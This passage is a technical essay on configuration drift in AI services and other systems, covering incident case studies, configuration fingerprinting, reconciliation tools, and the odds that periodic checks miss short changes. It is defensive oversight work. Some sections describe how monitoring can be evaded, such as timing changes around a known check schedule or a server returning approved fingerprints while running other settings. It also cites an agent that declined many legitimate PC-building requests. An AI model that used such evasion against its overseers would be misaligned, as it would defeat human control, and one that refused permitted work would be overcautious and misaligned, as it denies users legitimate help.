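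The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, partly because staff and customers were on different configurations. The bug involved the tool's handling of past conversation, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's extended reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when engineers later gave it the faulty change and all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. Someone auditing a configuration may also need several repositories to work out what one setting does.

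The three changes were deliberate releases, so they fit none of the four kinds of divergence. There may have been some drift at the end, because Anthropic released the bug fix in version 2.1.101 of the tool, and a customer's copy presumably kept the bug until it updated.

Anthropic lacked a quick way to connect a complaint with the configuration behind it. If each complaint had come with a fingerprint of the settings that produced the answer, staff could have sorted the complaints by fingerprint and seen that they fell into groups. Instead, users did much of this work. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback through the tool, or posted specific examples that others could reproduce, made it possible to find the faults. It has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version.

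### Cloudflare's second change

Outside AI, operators have published more exact timelines of settings that went wrong. Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were increasing the amount of each request that the firewall holds in memory for inspection, from 128 KB to 1 MB, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. They rolled out this change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off with a second change, using a system that updates every server within seconds.

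The second change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic began to return errors. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and the errors stopped at 09:12, about 25 minutes after they began.

Cloudflare's engineers had followed the standard procedure for their kill switch, which disables a firewall rule that is causing problems, but nobody had ever used it on a rule that starts a second set of rules. When they did, code in the older version of Cloudflare's software looked for a result that did not exist and failed. The fault had been in that code for years. The newer version did not have it, and on the older version only customers with a particular set of firewall rules had errors.

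Cloudflare does not say in its account whether the setting was also in a signed repository. If it was, the record matched the servers throughout the outage, and comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The same value broke some websites and left others working, so a useful fingerprint has to include the version of the software that reads the setting. Engineers reversed the change after 24 minutes, so an hourly check would have had about a 40% chance of running while it was in place.

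A similar outage had occurred on 18 November. Cloudflare had started work on rolling out configuration changes gradually but had not finished when the second outage happened.

### The server that Knight Capital missed

One out-of-date server cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). At the time, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It accepted the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

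Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician did not copy the code to one of them, so that server still had the old code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. In this kind of divergence, an approved change has not reached every intended server.

The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. On 1 August 2012, seven servers handled orders with the flag correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without a limit.

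That server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, these produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff that mentioned the order router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Once trading began, senior staff saw the unexpected holdings build up but could not quickly identify their source.

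In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left the old code on all eight. This made things worse because orders with the flag now activated Power Peg on every server. Removing a new release is a common first step when problems follow an installation, but here the new release was working and the fault was on the server without it. An up-to-date list of the code on each server would have made that clear.

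Knight's servers had differed for up to five days before trading revealed the difference. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

Knight had also mixed up test and live data in October 2011. It used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one trading desk was still generating prices from that data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added a test data check to its list for such exercises, but the SEC found that it did not look more broadly at what else could send wrong orders to the market.

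Knight's written description of its controls also had gaps. The rule required such a description from July 2011, but Knight left that same trading desk out of it until July 2012. Reviewers had to spend considerable time finding out what was missing before they could assess the controls themselves. Meanwhile, the chief executive signed the annual certification after hearing that revisions to the description were pending.

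### How soon people noticed

The five cases differ most in how long they lasted, which seems to depend on how much trouble each one caused the people who could report it.

| Case | First sign | Time until correction | Could a comparison with the record have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractor traffic | Not in the published accounts | About 11 months | Only by working out the settings for that traffic |
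| Grok | Offensive answers | Not in Willison's posts | Only if the internal record lacked the sentence too |
| Claude Code | Customers' complaints | 34, 15 and 4 days | No |
| Cloudflare | Automated alerts | 25 minutes | Not if the change was on record |
| Knight Capital | Unread e-mails, then unexpected holdings | Up to 5 days, then 45 minutes of trading | Yes, by comparing the code on each server |

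Cloudflare's change broke websites, and its alerts detected the errors within three minutes. Claude Code still worked but had become worse for customers, and it took longer to establish that anything was wrong. Contractors at Anthropic had no such reason to complain, because a model with the classifiers off just answers more questions, and someone who gets a harmful answer is unlikely to report it.

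The same asymmetry applies to a safety threshold. Users will complain about refusals if an engineer mistakenly makes a filter too strict, but if the filter is too lenient, the service seems to work normally or even better. Operators therefore can't rely on complaints and quality scores to find the changes that weaken their safeguards.

In four of the cases, a switch caused trouble by interacting with other code in a way nobody had expected. Anthropic's internal flag also covered contractors and stopped the logging, and a clearing rule that should have applied once applied on every turn. Cloudflare's kill switch was applied to a type of rule it had never disabled before, and Knight's flag still activated a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. A record of the switch's value would have been accurate in all four cases, but a reader would also have needed the code that acted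 on it.

### Cases that stay unpublished

These five cases can't show how common divergence is, because they include only divergences that someone noticed and published. For example, if operators noticed one in five silent divergences and published one in ten of those, each published case would represent fifty divergences. These rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

The five cases became public for different reasons. Failing websites and falling profits are hard to hide, and in Knight's case a regulator investigated. Customers and the public had already seen the effects in Claude Code and Grok, so the companies had reason to explain them. Only the gap in Anthropic's classifiers had no visible effect, and it became public because the company chose to disclose it.

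Published cases of silent divergence also likely lasted longer than average. An operator that inspects its live settings on one random day a year has a more than 90% chance of catching a change that lasted eleven months, but only a 1 in 365 chance of catching one that lasted a single day. Short changes can therefore be much more common than long ones and still almost never appear in incident reports.

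Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. In August 2026 The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have looked and not published the results.

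## Reading and fingerprinting the configuration in use

An engineer has to read a server's current settings from the running program, after it has applied every override. The configuration store holds the settings the operator wants, and a deployment tool's status page may show only that the tool sent them.

Grafana Labs' *Effective configuration in Fleet Management* (2026) describes this problem in a product that manages collectors, programs that gather monitoring data. Collectors check for new settings periodically, and it can be hard to tell whether one has loaded them or hit an error. Since April 2026, the product has shown the server's version of the configuration and the running version together while a change is pending.

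A collector may combine the settings it receives with those on its own machine, or ignore the new settings. OpenTelemetry's *Open Agent Management Protocol*, a standard for managing such programs, therefore has them report their effective configuration, meaning the settings they are actually using.

Envoy, a program that routes network traffic, can list its loaded settings with the time of the last successful update. If Envoy rejected an update, the list also gives the reason, according to Envoy's *ConfigDump (proto)*. An engineer who checked only the configuration store would mistake the rejected version for the current one. Envoy can also use two versions at once, because an old one may still serve traffic while Envoy phases it out.

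Some programs that run language models have a similar feature. *Add "/server_info" endpoint in api_server to retrieve the vllm_config* (Cangxihui, 2025) added an endpoint to vLLM, an open-source example, that returns its running configuration. That configuration doesn't include a safety threshold that another program applies to the reply afterwards, so the operator has to collect settings from every program that handles a request.

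### From settings to a fingerprint

The program should gather the resolved values into a single object when a request arrives, and use that object until the reply is finished. Otherwise, the same request could use a system prompt from before a change and a safety threshold from after it. The object has to include defaults and fallback values, such as the 0.90 that server B used in the earlier threshold example.

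The operator then has to choose which fields to include. Quadri's list has 18, including the agent's level of access. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) illustrates why the model's name is not enough. Anthropic's command-line agent declined to act on 32% of test cases from a forum about building PCs when it ran under the alias "opus", but on only 7–11% with a pinned model version. The paper attributes most of the gap to the program around the model and its system prompt. That seems inconsistent with the pinned result, which came from the same agent, so the cause is unclear. Even so, the paper sensibly advises recording the exact model version, the alias, the surrounding program and the system prompt.

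A version number can stay the same while the thing it describes changes. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to outside tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Some of the seven reported weather or air quality, which change anyway, but three others seem to have changed when someone reinstalled their software. Hashing the installed files would detect that kind of change, but not a change in a tool that runs on another company's machines. Quadri lists changes in tools' environments among those that the 18-field fingerprint can't detect.

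Before hashing the object, the program has to put it in a standard form, because two files with the same settings can differ in spacing or in the order of their keys. Many programs store settings as JSON, a text format made of named values. These two lines of JSON have the same meaning:

```
{"temperature": 0.70, "safety_threshold": 0.80, "model": "m-4"}
{"model":"m-4", "safety_threshold":8e-1, "temperature":0.7}
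```

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, give rules that turn both into the same text. The program removes spaces between elements, sorts keys at every level, writes numbers in one fixed way and encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes:

```
{"model":"m-4","safety_threshold":0.8,"temperature":0.7}
```

If $J$ is this conversion and $H$ the hash function, the fingerprint of an effective configuration $E$ is

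$$f = H\big(J(E)\big).$$

The scheme rounds numbers to double precision, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992, and two long numeric identifiers could get the same fingerprint. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as strings. The scheme also keeps the order of lists. That is right for a list of tools the model reads in sequence, but an operator may want to sort a list of blocked categories before fingerprinting it. The scheme does not fill in missing defaults, so a file that omits a setting and one that spells out its default get different fingerprints.

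Sorting the keys can also hide a difference that reaches the model. If a program pastes a tool's JSON description into the prompt, the model receives the keys in the order they were written. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) dealt with this by logging two SHA-256 hashes of every request, one of the standard form and one of the request in its original order.

The program must calculate the hash from the values it is using. If it only repeats an identifier that came with the settings, a later edit on the server will not change the identifier. In OpenTelemetry's protocol, for example, the management server calculates the hashes for software packages, and the managed program only stores and compares them.

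An operator that rents its model from another company can't hash that company's settings, but it may get an identifier for them. OpenAI has returned replies with a `system_fingerprint`, which identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. Microsoft offers the same field and says customers can use it to monitor backend changes. Customers can see that something changed but not what. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports three different fingerprints for a single model name, GPT-4.1-mini, in one set of experiments in August 2026.

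### Prompts with blanks

Many operators store a prompt as a template, with blanks the program fills in for each request. After an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI published Grok's prompts and promised to keep them up to date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The company's GitHub account, now named SpaceXAI, lists them as Jinja, a template language. A reader of a Jinja file sees the fixed text and the names of the blanks, but not what the program puts in them.

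Suppose a template consists of the sentence "You are a support assistant" and a blank called `notice`, which the program fills from a database, normally with a line about opening hours. If someone replaces that line with "Answer questions about weapons without warnings", the model receives a new instruction, but the template's fingerprint still matches the repository because the template hasn't changed.

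Hashing the finished prompt would detect the change, but that hash also changes every midnight because of the date, so an alarm on every new value would soon be useless. It is better to hash the template and each blank's contents separately, and to apply a different rule to each blank. The date only has to be a valid date. The notice can contain instructions, so its hash should match that of a text someone has approved. Jinja templates can also contain conditions, which let a blank with the value "yes" or "no" add or remove whole paragraphs. The operator should treat such a blank as a setting.

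The program may also add text outside the template, such as descriptions of the tools available to the model. The Future of Life Institute cites Willison's observation that one developer's published prompt leaves these out. A fingerprint of everything sent to the model covers them. It also lets auditors check the other hashes by filling in the template again and comparing the result. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) did this for its own experiments, and the rebuilt prompts matched the stored hashes. But it did not keep the source code for every run, so no single commit fully describes them all. An operator should therefore also log which build of the program filled in the template.

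### Flags and experiments

A service with many feature flags has many valid configurations at once. Each flag that can be on or off doubles the number, so ten independent flags allow

$$2^{10}=1{,}024$$

configurations, and twenty allow more than a million. If the operator hashed only the final settings, the record would need a list of 1,024 allowed fingerprints, and one edit to a shared setting would replace all of them.

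The operator can avoid this by hashing the flag rules separately from the result. Let $C$ be the settings before any flags apply, $R$ the set of flag rules, and $x$ the facts about a request that the rules use, such as account type. The rules select a branch $b=R(x)$, which for ten flags is a list of ten on/off values. The program logs $H(J(C))$, $H(J(R))$ and $b$. The two hashes change only when someone edits the settings or the rules, so the record usually needs only one approved value of each.

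An auditor can then apply the rules to $x$ and check that they give $b$. If they give a different branch, something outside the rules, such as a forced override, selected the branch in use. The operator has to keep $x$ or be able to reconstruct it for this check. When a flag assigns users to an experiment at random, $x$ includes the user identifier or random number that determined the assignment.

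OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events* has separate fields for the version of the rules, the selected variant and the reason for the result. Values for the reason include `cached`, `stale`, `error` and `default` (the program used a fallback). An investigator could use the reason to see that a server had lost contact with the flag service. The standard recommends a log event for every flag evaluation, so a million requests that each evaluate ten flags would produce ten million events. Putting all ten results in the request's own log entry takes less space.

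A complete entry could look like this:

| Field | When it changes |
|---|---|
| Time, in UTC | Every request |
| Server and process identifier | Another server handles the request, or the program restarts |
| Fingerprint of the program build | A new release, including new fallback values |
| Fingerprint of the settings before flags | An edit, an override or a stale copy |
| Fingerprint of the flag rules | An edit to a rule |
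| Selected branch and reason | The user, the traffic source or an outage |
| Fingerprint of the prompt template | An edit to the wording |
| Fingerprints of the blanks' contents | Often every request |
| Checks that ran | The kind of traffic |
| Model vendor's fingerprint | A change at the vendor |

The list of checks that ran is meant for cases like Anthropic's contractor traffic, which a flag exempted from the classifiers. Quadri's system has a comparable field for human oversight. The system logs how people were actually involved in each of an agent's calls and raises an alert if this differs from what the agent's settings specify.

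### Every request or periodic snapshots

Fingerprints make it practical to record the configuration used for every request. A service with 50 million requests a day and a 20-kilobyte system prompt would need a terabyte a day to store the full prompt each time. Storing a fingerprint instead, in an entry of about 200 bytes, would take 10 gigabytes a day. The operator also has to store each distinct text once, filed under its fingerprint, because the text can't be recovered from the hash. Hourly snapshots of 1,000 servers, at 20 kilobytes each, would take less than half a gigabyte a day.

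Recording the full text also raises privacy problems. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions and messages by default, because they are sensitive and often large. For production, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and logging a reference to it. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores only hashes of each prompt and reply unless the user asks for the full text.

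A plain hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If one of the blanks contains the user's city, anyone with the log can hash city names until one matches. The operator can prevent this with a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

Tools that remove personal data can make the log inaccurate. OpenTelemetry lets an operator add code that edits instructions before the program logs them, and recommends recording the edited version. The program should therefore calculate the fingerprint from the text it sends to the model, before that code runs.

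Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of requests, so they can easily miss rare configurations. In the GPT-4.1-mini experiments, one of the three fingerprints appeared in 22 of 2,843 trials. A random 1% sample would have had about an 80% chance of missing all 22.

Periodic snapshots can miss short-lived changes, and they can't include settings that arrive in a request's header. But they cover servers that have no traffic, such as standby spares, and traffic that a faulty rule exempts from logging. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends regular snapshots to find drift that has built up over months.

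A program can also report its settings whenever they change. Under OpenTelemetry's protocol, it sends its effective configuration only after a change and numbers its messages so that the management server can detect missing ones. It can optionally send a regular signal, every 30 seconds by default, which helps the server distinguish a program with nothing new to report from one that has stopped. Reporting changes this way adds little overhead and can reveal short changes between snapshots, but it only works if the program detects the change. An operator that needs a complete record would do best to both log a fingerprint with every request and take snapshots.

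All these methods depend on the server reporting its own settings accurately. A bug could make the program hash the approved file while using other values, and someone who controls the program could make it return the approved fingerprint whatever it runs. Engineers can look for the bug by changing a harmless setting on a test server and checking whether the fingerprint changes. That test would not catch a program that reports correctly in tests and falsely in production, so an outsider needs evidence that does not depend on the server's own reports, such as hardware attestation.

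## Comparing the live configuration with the record continuously

A fingerprint reveals drift only when someone compares it with the record. Operators usually leave this to a program that repeats the comparison at intervals and then corrects the live settings or the record, a process engineers call reconciliation. Each round has five steps:

1. Fetch the recorded configuration from the repository, check its signature and note which commit it came from.
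2. Read the effective configuration from the servers.
3. Compare the two.
4. Classify any difference by its likely cause.
5. Revert the live setting, update the record or raise an alarm.

The fourth step is the hardest to automate. If the repository has a safety threshold of 0.70 and a server uses 0.80, the server may not have received the latest commit yet, or someone may have changed it by hand. A program can tell these cases apart if it also keeps the value it last deployed. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes a three-way comparison of this kind in CloudFormation, a tool that builds cloud resources from text files. For a threshold, the possible results are:

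| Last deployed | Live | Record now | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A new commit has not reached the server |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Someone or something changed the live value |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Both changed |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Someone committed the live value afterwards |

In the third row, deploying the new commit would raise the live threshold from 0.60 to 0.70, perhaps during an incident in which an engineer had deliberately lowered it. CloudFormation's traditional preview compares only the old file with the new one, so it would show a drop from 0.80 to 0.70, and a reviewer would think the deployment made the filter stricter. CloudFormation still falls back on that two-way comparison for some resource types, including the aliases that determine which version of a Bedrock agent an application uses.

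### Which settings the tools compare

Argo CD and Flux keep a Kubernetes cluster in line with a Git repository. Kubernetes is a system that runs programs across a group of servers and stores their settings as objects. HashiCorp's Terraform does a similar job to CloudFormation. The four tools treat a manual edit to the live system differently:

| Tool | When it compares | Default response to a manual edit |
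|---|---|---|
| Argo CD | Every 2 to 3 minutes | Reports it |
| Flux | At an interval the operator sets, at least 60 seconds | Reverts it |
| Terraform, hosted version | Periodically, once the operator switches checks on | Reports it and proposes a correction |
| CloudFormation | When someone starts a check | Reports it |

According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, Argo CD reverts manual edits only if the operator turns on self-heal, which by default waits five seconds before trying again. If Argo CD fails to apply a commit, it retries automatically only if the operator has configured it to. A stricter threshold could therefore be in the repository for days without reaching the cluster.

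Terraform's checks can stop without anyone deciding to stop them. A new deployment cancels a check in progress, and HashiCorp's *Health* warns that workspaces with frequent deployments may not get checked at all. A failed deployment or preview pauses the checks until the next success. That pause may come just when engineers are making repairs by hand. An operator should record when each comparison last finished and raise an alarm if one is overdue.

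All four tools compare only the settings they track. CloudFormation checks a property only if someone has set it explicitly, so it misses changes to settings that the file leaves at their defaults. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* advises operators to set such defaults explicitly. CloudFormation also can't compare the source code of Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. If an operator keeps a content filter in one, someone could rewrite the filter without causing a drift warning. If CloudFormation can't check anything in a group of resources, it still gives the group the status `IN_SYNC`.

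Terraform's drift comparison has similar gaps. HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* gives the examples of a hand-edited security setting that the Terraform files don't manage and a user account created outside Terraform. Operators can cover some of these gaps with their own checks, which Terraform runs along with the drift comparison. For example, a check could test whether a content filter that another team manages is still on.

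Argo CD can report objects that belong to none of its applications, but only if the operator turns this on. Argo CD's *Orphaned Resources Monitoring* lists several exceptions, and operators can add more using wildcards. By default, Argo CD also leaves an object in the cluster after someone removes it from Git. Deleting a permissive configuration from the repository may therefore not remove it from production.

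Flux lets a committed file contain blanks, which it fills from other objects in the cluster. If the safety threshold is one of those blanks and its value comes from an object that isn't in Git, Flux will apply whatever value that object contains. The template matches the repository, as in the earlier example of a prompt with an unapproved notice, but the threshold may not.

Argo CD and Flux also compare objects stored in the cluster, which may differ from the values a program has in memory. They do not read a flag platform's targeting rules or a prompt in a vendor's tool. AWS acknowledges the same problem with CloudFormation, which can't consistently manage agents' prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions, and advises keeping them in a separate, versioned store. AWS Config, which tracks resource settings in an account, covers some of these. AWS added Bedrock prompts and agent runtimes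 to it in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). It also covers guardrails, but not in every region (AWS, *Resource Coverage by Region Availability*). For the remaining settings, the operator has to write a comparison program that uses the fingerprints described in the previous section.

### Fields that operators exclude

Operators often have good reasons to exclude a field from the comparison. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a small cluster where Git specified more copies of a program than the autoscaler, which adjusts the number to demand, would have run. Each time Flux restored Git's number, the cluster ran out of room and added a server. The autoscaler then reduced the number of copies, and the cluster removed the now-idle server. This repeated at every interval until it became a serious incident.

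Since August 2026, Flux users have been able to exclude single fields. If another program has taken control of an excluded field, Flux leaves it in control. Otherwise, Flux keeps the live value, even if someone set it by hand. Previously, users could only exclude a whole resource or switch off correction for a whole group of resources, so excluding single fields leaves more settings under comparison.

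Flux's exclusion rules would be dangerous for a safety threshold. Suppose an operator excludes the threshold field because a tuning program adjusts it, and the live value reaches 0.95. If staff then commit 0.70, Flux will not apply it while the tuning program owns the field. Flux's preview command also leaves out excluded fields, so it won't show the difference between 0.70 and 0.95. A rule that doesn't name its target applies to every resource in the group, so an exclusion meant for one program can also cover a field with the same path in another.

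Terraform's equivalent is `ignore_changes`, which HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* describes as a way to share control of a resource with another process. According to Argo CD's *Diffing Customization*, the tool can also ignore every field written by a named program, across all the applications Argo CD manages.

Operators exclude some fields because they cause false alarms. Kubernetes may rewrite `100m` of processor time as `0.1`, and CloudFormation reports drift if a file has 1024 MB and the live setting is 1 GB. Converting both values to a standard form, like the one used for fingerprints, removes many such differences without hiding real ones. Operators should keep the list of exclusions in the signed repository and review changes to it as carefully as changes to the settings themselves. If another program must control a field, they can replace the exclusion with an allowed range, such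 as 0.60 to 0.80 for a threshold, and raise an alarm when the value falls outside it.

### When to revert

Automatic reverting suits a setting that has one owner, a recorded value known to work and no current emergency. It limits how long an unauthorised change lasts without requiring anyone to be awake. But the value alone doesn't show why someone changed it. Suppose an engineer finds that a new jailbreak produces replies scoring around 0.70, and lowers the live threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 to block them. With self-heal on, Argo CD could restore 0.80 within seconds, and the replies would get through again.

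The engineer could first pause the tool to protect the emergency value. In Flux, a pause also stops new commits from reaching that group of resources and stops drift detection for all of them until someone ends the pause. A safer comparison program would recognise a registered emergency override, limited to one field and a set time, and keep checking everything else.

A threshold has a direction, and an operator can use that to choose the response:

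| Difference found | Response |
|---|---|
| The live value weakens a safeguard and no override covers it | Revert and alert staff |
| The live value strengthens a safeguard | Keep it and alert staff |
| A current override covers exactly this value | Keep it until the override expires |
| Most of the fleet changed at the same moment | Check the record and the monitoring tool before reverting |
| The program could not read the live value | Treat the state as unknown and alert staff |

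Under this rule, the service may refuse some requests unnecessarily while staff investigate a stricter value. The rule works less well for system prompts, because a program can't reliably determine whether a reworded instruction is stricter. For prompts, an operator could revert to the last approved text, which has at least been reviewed, unless an override is in force. If the live change affects several settings, the program should revert them together or not at all, because restoring an old prompt while leaving a new model in place could create a combination that nobody has tested.

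Reverting an unrecorded change still leaves the log incomplete. If someone raises a threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 and the program restores it eight minutes later, the live system matches the repository again, but the repository has no entry for the eight minutes at 0.95. The program therefore has to log every difference it corrects, along with the value it found, when it first found it, and when the last matching check ran. The change was made between those two times.

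### When to accept a live change

The other option is to copy the live value into the repository. HashiCorp recommends this when the team wants to keep the change, since Terraform would otherwise undo it at the next deployment. But an unauthorised change can get a valid signature this way. Once the repository also has 0.95, every later comparison passes, and the commit looks like any other.

To prevent this, someone other than the person who made the live change should approve the commit. The commit should also include when the value took effect, who set it, and a link to the log entry from the system where they made the change. Otherwise the history will show 0.95 taking effect on the date of the commit, and the record for the preceding hours or weeks will still be wrong.

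Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, tried to automate copying manual changes back into Terraform files with a system called NSync. In interviews at a major cloud provider, they identified three situations in which engineers bypass Terraform. During an incident, engineers need a fix immediately. When tuning performance, they try many values, and writing and deploying code for each trial takes longer than clicking a button. While debugging, they switch on extra logging or temporary dashboards. In all three, drift remains because nobody copies the final change back into the files.

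NSync works from the cloud provider's log of API calls, since consoles, command-line tools and Terraform all make changes through them. It first discards read-only calls and repeated attempts. A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something, and fixed rules reduce the list to changes that lasted. Next, an agent edits the Terraform files, using a report of the remaining differences and periodically reviewing its own edits. It keeps lessons from earlier successes in a text file for each project.

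The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, with between 47 and 1,930 resources each. They took most of the cases from AWS's instructions for routine tasks, such as switching on monitoring for a server. For each case, a language model wrote a changed version of the Terraform files, which gave the researchers a known correct answer. They deployed this version from a separate workspace that NSync could not see. A patch passed if Terraform then found nothing left to do except import resources that already existed. The baseline was an agent with the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only general tools for editing files and running commands.

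| System | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync without stored lessons | 76% | 95% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The single-attempt figure is more useful to an operator, who has no answer key for choosing among three patches. A fifth of NSync's patches were wrong, so someone has to review each one. A newer model would probably do better. The stored lessons didn't help on every project, and on one they lowered the single-attempt success rate from 70% to 65%.

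The report of remaining differences contributed most to NSync's accuracy. Without it, the three-attempt rate on one project fell from 98% to 60%, and without the self-review it fell to 81%. Condensing the API log saved computation but did not raise accuracy on that project. Most of NSync's remaining failures occurred when it imported resources that someone had created outside Terraform. In one case, it put a resource's name and identifier in the wrong order.

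The baseline agent often concluded that applying the old files again would fix the drift. That would have undone the live change, so the test, which treated every live change as wanted, counted this answer as wrong. It would have been the right answer if the change had been unauthorised. NSync accepts all drift, and Yang and colleagues leave the choice between reverting and accepting to future work.

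NSync also aims to describe the present state rather than a complete history. If someone detached a content filter at 14:00 and reattached it at 14:08, the rules would cancel the two events. NSync also removes the times of the calls. An operator that used it to maintain a change log would have to keep the original API log and link each patch to the calls that produced it.

### When the monitoring tool is wrong

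All these responses depend on reading the live system accurately. Abuzakuk and colleagues studied what happens when an AI agent's monitoring tools return wrong data without an error message. Their system, RIVA, divides the work between two agents. One picks a property to check and interprets the results, and the other writes and runs the commands. The first agent cannot reach a conclusion until a set number of different tools have checked the same property. For example, to check whether a server is reachable, RIVA might ping it and send it a message, on the assumption that two tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

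The researchers used AIOpsLab, a test environment from Microsoft Research that runs small cloud applications and introduces faults into them. The agents had to detect a fault, locate it or explain its cause. In some runs, the tool for reading logs or the one for reading performance metrics returned empty text. The baseline, ReAct, was a single agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools. Both systems used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers ran each task five times.

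| Agent | All tools correct | Log tool returned nothing | Metrics tool returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the two faulty tools, RIVA with two checks per property succeeded in 50.0% of runs and ReAct in 27.3%. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's advantage when the tools work correctly to the division of work between two agents. But RIVA with one check per property did no better than ReAct, even though it still had two agents, so the second check seems to have been essential.

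The results are weaker evidence about faulty tools. ReAct's average hardly fell when a tool failed, and RIVA's rose. On detection tasks, ReAct's success rate rose from 50% to 62.5% when the log tool returned nothing, apparently because the agent turned to the metrics, which were shorter and easier to interpret. On tasks that required locating a fault, RIVA's success rate fell from 40% to 20% with faulty tools. Its second agent sometimes had to look up a service's name before running a command, but it did not save the name and had to look it up again the next time.

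When the agent was required to check each property in three ways, it never succeeded, because AIOpsLab rarely offered a third way and the agent kept trying until it ran out of steps. A comparison program with such a rule should report a setting as unverified when it runs out of independent checks.

These tasks involved diagnosing faults, not comparing settings with a record, and a 50% success rate is far too low for an agent that reverts safety settings unattended. Empty text is also easier to notice than a plausible but outdated value. Still, cross-checking configuration takes little effort. A program can read a threshold from both the configuration service and the fingerprint that the server calculates, and flag any mismatch for investigation. The two readings must not come from the same cache, because an error in the cache would then appear in both.

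A program should not treat an empty list of overrides as proof that there are none, because a console's API may return an empty list when it fails. Argo CD has a safeguard against a similar mistake with the list of desired resources. If that list is empty, Argo CD does not delete everything by default, even when automatic deletion is on.

### How much a periodic check can miss

Even a comparison that never misreads a setting can miss a change that ends before the next check. Suppose a change lasts $d$ minutes and checks take place every $T$ minutes. If the change starts at a random point in the schedule, the probability that at least one check finds it is

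$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{T}\right).$$

For an 8-minute change and an hourly check, this is 8/60, or about 13%. If there are ten such changes at independent times, the probability that all ten escape is

$$\left(1-\frac{8}{60}\right)^{10}\approx 0.24.$$

So an operator could have ten unrecorded changes of this length and still have about a one in four chance that the checks find none of them. Checking every ten minutes, as in Flux's *Kustomization*, would have an 80% chance of finding a single 8-minute change. Argo CD compares at least every three minutes, so it would certainly find the change if it had access to the setting.

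The formula doesn't hold when the person making the change knows the schedule. If the check runs on the hour, an engineer can make a change at five past and undo it before the next check. If the check runs at a random minute in each hour, the engineer can't plan around it, and an 8-minute change still has about a 13% chance of being detected.

Checking only some of the servers introduces a second gap. If a fraction $p$ of a large fleet differs from the record, a random sample of $n$ servers includes at least one of them with probability

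$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.01$, this reaches 95% at $n=299$. If all 299 match, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of servers differ, but in a fleet of 10,000 that could still be 99 servers. Sampling is also poor at finding a single bad server, since checking 299 servers in a fleet of 1,000 would find it only 30% of the time. One of Knight Capital's eight servers was wrong, so checking four would have had a 50% chance of missing it.

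If a change affects 1% of servers for 8 minutes, an hourly check of 299 servers has about a 13% chance of finding it. That is the 0.95 probability that the sample includes an affected server, multiplied by the 0.13 probability that the check runs during those 8 minutes. Checking more servers would barely help, because nearly all the risk comes from the time between checks. Fingerprints are small enough to collect from every server every minute, so sampling makes sense mainly for checks that take more work, such as logging in to compare files. The sample should also include servers that handle each kind of traffic.

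### Adding event logs

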